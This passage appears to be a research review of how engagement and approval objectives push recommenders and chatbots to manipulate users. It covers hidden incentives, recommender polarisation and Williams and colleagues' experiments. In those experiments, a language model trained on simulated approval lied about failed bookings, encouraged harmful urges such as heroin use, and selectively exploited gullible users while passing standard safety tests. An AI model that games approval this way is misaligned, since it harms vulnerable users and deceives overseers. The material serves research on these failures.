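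Some methods that look neutral come close to rewarding a system for preserving users' current preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggested learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the system according to the frozen model. This removes the incentive to manipulate preferences, but Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that it would serve people well. If a user develops an interest in politics of their own accord, a recommender with an outdated model will keep showing them very little political content.

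Carroll and colleagues call a stronger form of this problem "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would later have come to question them. Updating the model from time to time might not help, because Charlie may express the same preferences again by then.

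A developer could instead require that users' preferences develop just as they would if the system did nothing. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only a system that does nothing satisfies this rule. Changing people is also the main purpose of some products, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful.

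One of the eight permits influence only if every version of the person that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. A lesson in writing messages might pass this test, but it would fail if the user could become someone who resents having spent time on it. The test can therefore rule out help that all but one of the user's possible future selves would welcome.

A developer who removes the right path may still end up with dependent users, because a system can systematically influence a variable without any incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues credit this point to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Suppose that users approve of ready-made messages at a rate of 0.85 and lessons at 0.80. An objective that counts only current approval has no path through users' later skill, but it still favours the ready-made message,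 and users still don't learn. The objective contains an incentive to supply ready-made messages but no incentive to keep users unskilled. An auditor who looked only for an incentive to keep users unskilled would clear this objective, so the audit also has to estimate how the replies it favours affect users.

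## How a change in training reveals a hidden incentive

An objective can reward a behaviour that training does not reinforce. In the earlier comparison of teaching and answering, ready-made answers collected more approvals in total because users came back more often. But if training credits each reply only with its own rating, those later ratings do not reinforce answering without teaching. If the developer also starts choosing between versions of the assistant by their total ratings over a week, the behaviour can become more common even though the reward has not changed.

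Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this effect in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They kept the performance measure fixed, changed only the training procedure, and got very different behaviour.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs that the system's own outputs cause. Suppose a program learns to predict car crashes from summer data. If it warns drivers and they brake in time, crashes become rarer, so the program has changed its own inputs. Snow would also change its inputs, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the snow. An auto-induced shift can be exactly what the designer wanted, as the drop in crashes suggests.

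Krueger and colleagues consider recommenders, where the same kind of change can look like better performance. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which changes who the users are. It may also change what a given user wants, since people tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it once. Either way, the site's click predictions can become more accurate because the users are easier to predict. An assistant could likewise lose the users who wanted lessons, while those who stay get worse at writing messages themselves.

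### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three questions about an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would raise measured performance, and otherwise *absent*.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* it by actually performing the behaviour, and otherwise *eschews* it.

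If a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some users are harder to predict than others, it has an incentive to drive those users away. Myopic training, which credits an output only with its immediate reward, can hide this incentive because the benefit comes later, after those users leave. A slower process that compares whole recommenders over time may reveal it again. Even then, the recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because it can't identify which articles drive people away.

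Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives from their models. Every prediction model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test data out of training. The incentive remains, and the protection lasts only as long as the training procedure keeps hiding it.

It is hard to tell by observation that an incentive is hidden. If a large model doesn't show a behaviour, training may never have favoured it, the model may have been too weak to learn it, or the result may be luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive once training reveals it.

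### Two unit tests

They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In each one, a learner passes if it does the task as intended and fails if it sacrifices some performance now to make its future inputs more favourable.

In the supervised-learning test, a learner guesses two numbers each round with no information to go on. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² while a hidden switch is on, and is exactly zero while it is off. A guess above 0.5 for the second number turns the switch off for the next round.

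Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes an expected error of σ² on the first number one round later. It therefore lowers the total expected error over many rounds if σ² is well above 0.25. But ordinary training corrects each guess using only the current round's error, so it keeps moving the second guess back towards zero.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

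| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. It also puts the learner in the top row instead of the bottom row in the next round, which lowers that round's payoff by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 after the first round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. One that cooperates at random with probability *q* averages (*q* − 1)/2, so any increase in cooperation raises the long-run average.

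Confusingly, cooperation counts as failure here because it represents any investment in getting more favourable inputs later, such as not teaching users so that they return. A properly myopic learner should always defect.

The basic learner in this test has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. Krueger and colleagues made the learner myopic by setting the weight on future rewards to zero. In both tests, nearly all ordinary myopic learners passed.

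### Adding an outer loop

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly compares them. At each comparison, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Training each learner is the inner loop, and comparing and copying learners is the outer loop.

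With this addition, learners often failed both tests. They guessed above 0.5 for the second number and cooperated in the dilemma, although the inner loop was as myopic as before. Failures were more common in larger populations (the dilemma used 10 to 1,000 learners) and when fewer training steps passed between comparisons. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent comparisons give its behaviour more chances to spread. Population-based training can also select directly for a behaviour because it copies a learner's entire set of parameters, whereas many other outer-loop methods only adjust settings.

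One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer time-scale. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of the last few rewards. Learners cooperated when the sum covered more than one round, but not when it covered one.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, on that step's reward alone. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating only when the two learners enter the round with the same history, and a cooperator and a defector usually have different histories.

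The paper illustrates this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, the best score, so the outer loop copies it over a neighbour. In the next round the neighbour earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2. According to the paper, the cycle then repeats. If nothing else changes, though, the same rules lead back to cooperation. One round later both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three learners still earn 0, so the outer loop starts overwriting the defectors with cooperators. A new cooperator earns −1 at first, because it inherits a defector's last move, and the outer loop overwrites it with another cooperator. After a few more rounds all five cooperate again.

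### Myopia that fails without an outer loop

The correlation can also cause trouble in a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set a Q-learner to ignore future rewards and act at random a tenth of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, its estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But it tends to repeat itself, so its estimate for each action comes mostly from times when it had just taken that same action. In three of the five runs that the paper highlights, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

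This result is fragile. Across 30 runs, 10 learners ended up mostly cooperating, and only when the researchers started each learner with an artificial memory of repeated defection, then a first round that followed cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always defected. Still, the pattern lasted beyond the original 3,000 steps, as 50,000-step runs also showed it.

Later theory helps explain what these learners did. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied Q-learning and similar methods where rewards depend on the learner's general policy as well as its current action. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. Steady cooperation fails this condition because a single defection after a history of cooperation would earn 1/2. The learner would therefore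 be expected to keep switching, and in the failing runs its estimates for the two actions did stay close, at around −0.07. The theory fits these runs only loosely, since Bell and colleagues mostly assume that random exploration fades away.

For an auditor, these results mean that setting the weight on future rewards to zero in the configuration file doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. The learning algorithm also affects whether the system behaves myopically.

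### A simulated news site

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more loyal to the site in proportion to their interest in the top article, and seeing it makes them slightly more interested in its topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

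The researchers ran 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy rose faster. The user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests drifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically served only one type of user.

Faster change alone proves little, because a more accurate recommender would influence its users more anyway. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Those under population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was low. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed, which suggests that tests with weak models are not enough to clear a training process.

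The simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so even the recommenders without selection changed their users, and selection only added to that change. The results also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run *N* learners in *N* copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every step, so learner *i* spends step *t* in copy (*i* + *t*) mod *N*. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Since the outer loop ranks learners against each other, helping another learner lowers a learner's own chance of being copied. If there are more copies than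 steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

In the unit tests, swapping lowered cooperation back to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners. The main exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learner from ever cooperating in a majority of rounds.

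Swapping failed on the simulated news site. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it made learning harder when population-based training wasn't used. The researchers had doubted that the method would suit this environment. The copies of the environment start with identical users but drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience soon faces another with different interests.

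### Choosing between versions of an assistant

Applying Krueger and colleagues' result to a company's release process is an inference, because they didn't study chatbots, but the two-loop structure is similar. The inner loop is training that scores one reply at a time, and the outer loop is choosing between versions based on a week's engagement, as in Meta's seven-day tests. Users' ability to do things without the assistant plays the role of the learner's previous move, because it carries the effects of earlier replies into later scores. When the company builds the next version from the winning one, the winner's tendencies carry over.

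A week-long test that counts return visits can therefore favour ready-made messages over lessons, even if training on single replies favours neither. The company might try to avoid this by comparing only the thumbs-up rate on the last day. Given the correlation mechanism, this may not be enough, because ratings on day seven partly reflect how each version changed its audience over the previous six days. Users who wanted lessons may have left one version, and those who stayed may have learned to expect ready-made messages.

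The analogy is weakest on the amount of selection. *Non-myopia stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats engineers' adjustments to a training set-up as a form of outer loop, but says they may be fairly weak and choose among fewer candidates. The post leaves open whether they select strongly enough to matter. The unit tests also produced the least cooperation with small populations and long intervals, and a company that compares a few versions after long training runs is close to those conditions.

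A rough calculation shows how strong this effect might be. Suppose a company tests five candidates for each release, which vary at random in how much they encourage reliance, and this tendency has a correlation of 0.2 with measured engagement. The most engaging of the five will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in engagement, so choosing it raises the tendency to encourage reliance by about 0.2 × 1.16 = 0.23 standard deviations. If each release starts from the last winner, ten releases raise the tendency by about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would move it up or down by about 3.1 over the same ten releases.

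Under these assumptions, the assistant ends up encouraging more reliance than at the start in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% without selection. The figure is about 64% with two candidates per release, and about 93% with five candidates and forty releases. So weak selection can reveal an incentive, in that it produces the behaviour more often than chance would, but nobody could distinguish its effect from luck by looking at one company's last few releases.

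Real selection could be weaker than this. A company also rejects candidates for being unsafe or slow, and a week may be too short for users' lost skill to affect their visits. If the company trains each generation from a new base model, the next version inherits the training recipe and some of the data, but not the selected model's parameters.

It could also be stronger. Engineers study why a version won and build more of whatever they think made the difference, rather than varying their candidates at random. In the unit tests, the outer loop also had to overcome an inner loop that pushed steadily towards defection. Here, if users rate ready-made messages and lessons equally, single-reply training doesn't push either way, and a small advantage in the weekly test can decide which version wins. If users prefer the ready-made messages, both loops push in the same direction.

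A company could adapt context swapping by assigning each conversation, rather than each user, to a random version. If a ready-made message brings someone back, the next conversation may well go to a competing version, so the first version gains little from not teaching the user. But the company can then no longer tell which version is better for people over several weeks, including which one teaches them more. Random assignment also does not remove any advantage that ready-made messages have when a single reply is rated. The failure on the simulated news site is a reason to test this approach before relying on it.

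### What the unit tests can check

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, explains why it is difficult to audit a finished chatbot by checking whether it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. The test evaluates learning algorithms, which receive rewards and change in response, whereas someone has to tell a finished language model the goal. The model might also cooperate merely because its training text describes people who plan ahead. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to use material very unlike anything in that text, such as an invented language.

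Passing such a test wouldn't establish how a chatbot behaves in use either. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can start optimising an objective after training ends, with harmful side effects, because its outputs change the world and those changes affect its later outputs.

A developer who wants to find out whether version selection reveals an incentive for reliance would need to run a small copy of the whole process, including the choice between versions, on simulated users whose skills change in response to the replies they get. A second run with versions chosen at random would show how much of the change comes from selection. The simulated assistants would have to be good enough at the task to exploit the incentive, given the 60% threshold on the news site, or failing to find the incentive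 would be weak evidence that it is absent.

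## What recommender systems show

Recommender systems select what people see next on sites such as YouTube and Twitter (now X). Companies tuned them on clicks, viewing time and return visits long before anyone trained an assistant on user feedback, so they offer the longest record of the effects of such objectives. Much of the alarming evidence comes from simulations, which can show what a learning system would do if users reacted as the researchers assume, but testing that assumption requires studies of real users.

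### A recommender that polarises simulated users

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Whenever the recommender shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than one, capping that chance at 75%. This rule crudely models a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

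Showing a right-wing article to this left-wing user reduces the recommender's expected clicks by 0.3. If the article multiplied the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by an average of 1.1, for example, that chance would rise from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender would make up the lost clicks after showing about eight left-wing articles, with plenty of time left to gain more.

A Q-learning recommender learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences never change in the simulation, mostly got centrist articles from the start. The recommender also used the strategy on types of user absent from its training.

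Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a much simpler one, which picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then recommends whichever source has the highest click rate so far. The simpler recommender earned similar rewards without using polarisation as a strategy. Avoiding the harmful strategy would therefore have reduced reward only slightly, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. A developer who expects manipulation to show up as unusually high engagement could miss it.

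The researchers chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The neural-network versions that companies use might have settled on a good, harmless strategy instead. The result is therefore better evidence of what the objective rewards than of what a commercial recommender would learn. It also depends on a rule about polarisation that the researchers wrote themselves.

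### Estimating shifts before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest learning from data how users react instead. A company has records of what its earlier recommenders showed users and what those users picked. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from that user's history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume that people are more likely to pick what suits them, and train the network until its estimates predict the recorded choices.

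To test a new recommender, the company runs it on this model of the user. The recommender suggests items, the user model picks one, and the company adds the pick to the history. Repeating this forecasts how people's preferences would change if the company released the recommender.

The company also has to decide which changes in preferences are a problem. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and flag anything far from them, so they don't have to define bad changes. One is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how preferences change under random recommendations. They measure distance by comparing how much a user gets from the items they pick, given their present preferences, with how much they would have got from the same items with the safe preferences. A large gap means that the recommender is serving tastes the user wouldn't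 otherwise have had.

The penalised objective adds the three scores together with equal weight. In simulated tests, the results were:

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement by present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same items by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

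The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that made them more predictable. By the end, users were picking items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

The penalty stopped most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the myopic recommender, though, the penalised one had only about 8% less engagement, so the size of the loss depends heavily on what the company would otherwise have released.

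These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could observe. When the researchers scored the recommenders with their learned user model instead, the penalised long-term recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model greatly overestimated the unpenalised recommender, scoring it 2.05 by natural preferences when the true score was −1.09. A plausible explanation is that this recommender led users into states that the historical records barely covered. If so, a learned user model is least reliable for the systems that change people most, and an auditor should treat a good score from such a model with caution.

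### Longer sessions with less benefit

Both simulations involve a system that gains by changing people, but engagement can also mislead a company when users' preferences don't change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

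In their model, a user consumes items one after another and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to go on with probability *q*. For every item consumed, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they could be doing instead. The impulsive self cares only about the item in front of it. With probability *p*, which the paper calls moreishness, an item makes the impulsive self want another, and the user moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to.

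A session then has a part that the user wants, with an average length of 1/(1−*q*) items, and a part that they don't, with an average length of *p*/(1−*p*). The expected session length *T* and the expected net benefit *S* to the reflective self are:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self decides whether to visit. It foresees the loss of control, so it stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

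Suppose that *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and that the company can vary only how moreish its content is:

| Moreishness, *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Further down the table, the company sees sessions double in length, and then its users suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user no net benefit.

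The company could also have reached ten items per session by making content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.9, sessions average ten items and the net benefit is 10. An A/B test that measures session length gives the same result in both cases, even if the company wants to make its users happy.

The two effects often occur together, because content that is harder to put down may also be better. If the value of an item rises from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit until about *p* = 0.55, where the benefit peaks at six items per session. Engagement then keeps rising until about *p* = 0.90, where sessions exceed 14 items and no benefit is left.

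In this model, return visits are hardly a better measure of how much users benefit, even though the reflective self controls them. A user who gains almost nothing from a visit comes back as reliably as one who gains a lot, so the company gets no warning until people quit.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about the content that an engagement objective selects. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan, then recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The ranking is based on predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person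 followed, mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet.

Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). People felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (by 0.18).

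Twitter's own experiments found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. An auditor who compared this with users' overall verdict would have found that both favored the ranking, and would have missed the disagreement over politics. An assistant's overall ratings could hide the same kind of split, for example if users were happy with its help on spreadsheets but not on their relationships.

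Readers reported that the ranking left them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings on whether users come back, and people presumably return to what makes them feel good. Testing a feed on retention evidently doesn't guarantee that it won't upset users.

Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. The researchers rebuilt each person's timeline from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. The new timelines were less angry and partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might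 do better.

The audit captures a single moment, so it can't show how months of such a feed affect users. The algorithm influences even the audit's baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

### Training a feed to bring people back

At least one large platform, the Chinese video app Kuaishou, has trained a recommender directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. Eight existing models predict what a user will do with a video, such as how long they will watch or whether they will like it. The app ranks videos by a weighted sum of these predictions and shows the top six. The new system uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights for each request.

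The system is trained mainly to shorten the total time between a user's sessions, measured over many sessions. It also gets some reward for immediate watch time and interactions. Because it learns only which weightings tend to lead to a quick return, it doesn't have to identify which video brought someone back.

Kuaishou randomly assigned users to this system or to an older way of tuning the weights. After about 100 days, the new system's users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Retention gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply, so a one-week test would have detected little of the effect.

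These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues count even a 0.01% rise in retention on a short-video platform as statistically significant. *KuaiFormer* (2024), another paper on Kuaishou's recommender, treats a 0.1% gain in watch time as satisfactory because the app has 400 million users a day. A company that values gains this small is unlikely to voluntarily adopt a penalty that cuts engagement by 30%.

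If about 60% of users normally return the next day, an experiment would need more than ten million people in each group to detect a change as small as Kuaishou's. Outsiders can't run experiments that large, so a platform can select for effects on its users that no independent study could find.

Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects user satisfaction, but they report only app opens, daily users and retention. Their experiment shows that a company can increase return visits by training for them, but not whether the videos got better or the app just became harder to stop using.

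### Opinions that barely moved

Experiments on real viewers give little support to the popular fear that feeds radicalise people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four real recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some people saw two recommendations from each side, while others saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

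The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals, for example, chose liberal videos six percentage points more often. The recommendations also changed viewing time, which averaged 23 minutes, in two groups of moderates. One group stayed about seven minutes longer and the other left about five minutes sooner.

Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in the third experiment. The measure was sensitive enough to detect changes, since the choice of the first video moved moderates' opinions. In a fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to videos that grew steadily more extreme. Across all four experiments, they found no substantial effect of the kind critics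 had predicted.

Other research suggests that people who watch extreme videos mostly go looking for them. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which viewers often reached political videos through links on other sites, and another in which the audience for extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of another study, who concludes that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. However, the algorithm may have introduced people to the extreme channels they subscribe to.

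The experiments make it unlikely that half an hour of one-sided recommendations moves the average viewer's politics much, but they can't exclude slower effects. None of them could have detected a shift of 0.01 per session, and if such shifts added up without fading, 20 sessions would move someone across a fifth of the scale. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram, by Guess and colleagues, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But Liu and colleagues note that averages may hide effects on a few susceptible people, and that earlier versions of YouTube may have been worse. Researchers quoted by Paul, in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, add that even weak amplification can do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's.

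These experiments also differ from the simulations in that Liu and colleagues fixed the slant of their recommendations in advance, so no algorithm was learning how to change these particular viewers. An optimiser would search for any kind of influence that works, and the experiments tested only one plausible kind.

### From feeds to assistants

The evidence on opinions has little bearing on reliance. Friends, newspapers and years of habit all help to keep a person's politics stable, whereas the ability to write a good message to a date depends largely on practice, which a person loses when an assistant writes every message. Viewing time is closer to what an audit of reliance is meant to detect, and slanted recommendations sometimes had large effects on it within a single session.

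A recommender can only choose among things that other people have made, so it can't show a video that is both soothing and slightly unfinished if none exists. An assistant writes each reply for one user, so training can lead it to combinations that no human author would have thought to produce. It also has more good options. Milli and colleagues could only rearrange the tweets they had, while an assistant could write a fair account of an opposing view that none of those tweets contained.

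User choice is a weaker defence for an assistant than for YouTube. People choose to ask an assistant for a ready-made message, but they don't choose how often it offers to write the next one or whether it explains what it did. A developer could copy the Twitter audit by showing users two replies to their own requests and asking which kind they want more of. The audit would work less well for an assistant, because Twitter users can tell at once that a tweet annoys them, while someone may need months to notice that they can't write their own messages.

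Feeds also have a ready baseline, the chronological timeline, and Carroll and colleagues could use random recommendations as another. An assistant has no such baseline, since random replies would be useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat *W*, the value of the user's alternatives, as fixed. To fit an assistant, their model of the two selves must let *W* change, because a user's alternatives get worse if she loses a skill by relying on the assistant. In the earlier table, the user with *p* = 0.83 gained nothing from visiting and was about to quit. If the value of her alternatives falls from 1 to 0.5, her net benefit rises from 0 to 5, although the product gives her the same as before. She would return more willingly, and if asked whether she was better off with the product than without it, she could honestly answer yes, despite having lost the skill.

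Kuaishou's method may be easier to apply to assistants than it first appears, because it doesn't require tracing a return visit to a single reply. A company could leave the rest of its assistant's training unchanged and use return visits to set, for example, the weight on predicted hearts or the preferred length of a reply. The configuration file would then list the resulting numbers without showing that return visits were used to choose them.

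## Experiments that train language models on user approval

Unlike the simulated recommenders, a language model usually starts with safety training that discourages harmful replies, so it might not respond to the same kind of incentive. Williams and colleagues tested this by training a model on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice.

### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

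| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for acting on a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The booking system fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about a risky step, such as trying gambling | Play down the risk, so that more users take the step |
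| Politics | A user asks a question that hints at their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model also simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

They trained on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only individual replies marked good or bad, rather than pairs of replies to compare. KTO makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model, and its effect on a reply weakens once that reply's probability has changed a lot. The updated model then talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

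Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated chef, who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose, asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it "a great idea". The harmful behaviour surprised the researchers because KTO can only reinforce what the model happens to write, and the original model behaved well in almost every setting.

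The behaviour also spread beyond the training situations. A model trained only on action advice lied about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Harm increased in Google's Gemma 2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

In these first experiments every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would value a hard truth, so they repeated the training with only 2% of users gameable. Each user came with a short background note, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

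The model learned to encourage the gameable users' harmful urges and to behave well with everyone else. In one test, the researchers wrote two notes about Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger when the note described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when the note described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

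The average ratings in therapy talk show why a developer might miss this:

| | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

When 2% of users are gameable, the average rating across all users rises from about 6.7 to 7.1. Only about a ninth of that increase comes from the gameable users, because the model also gets better ratings from everyone else. A developer watching the average would see an ordinary improvement, and a test on a small random sample of users would probably include few of those harmed.

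In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the researchers varied the cue that identified them. The model learned to distinguish the two groups even when the only difference was whether a user's note mentioned liking red or blue. It struggled when the only cue was a subtle difference in the first message, but did better after a second message. In the conditions with the weakest cues, about 75% of conversations with gameable users became harmful, as did 20% of conversations with other users, in which the model had misjudged the user as gameable.

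### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing published safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, where a higher score is worse:

| | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
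|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, 100% gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The first test checks whether a user's suggestion changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second checks whether the model's feedback on a poem or an argument is warmer when the user likes the piece, and the third measures how often the model completes a sentence offensively. An evaluator relying on these scores would rate the therapy model trained with safety data as safer than the original. The booking model's scores didn't change, although it had learned to lie. None of these tests includes a failed booking or a user asking for permission to relapse.

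The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried four versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

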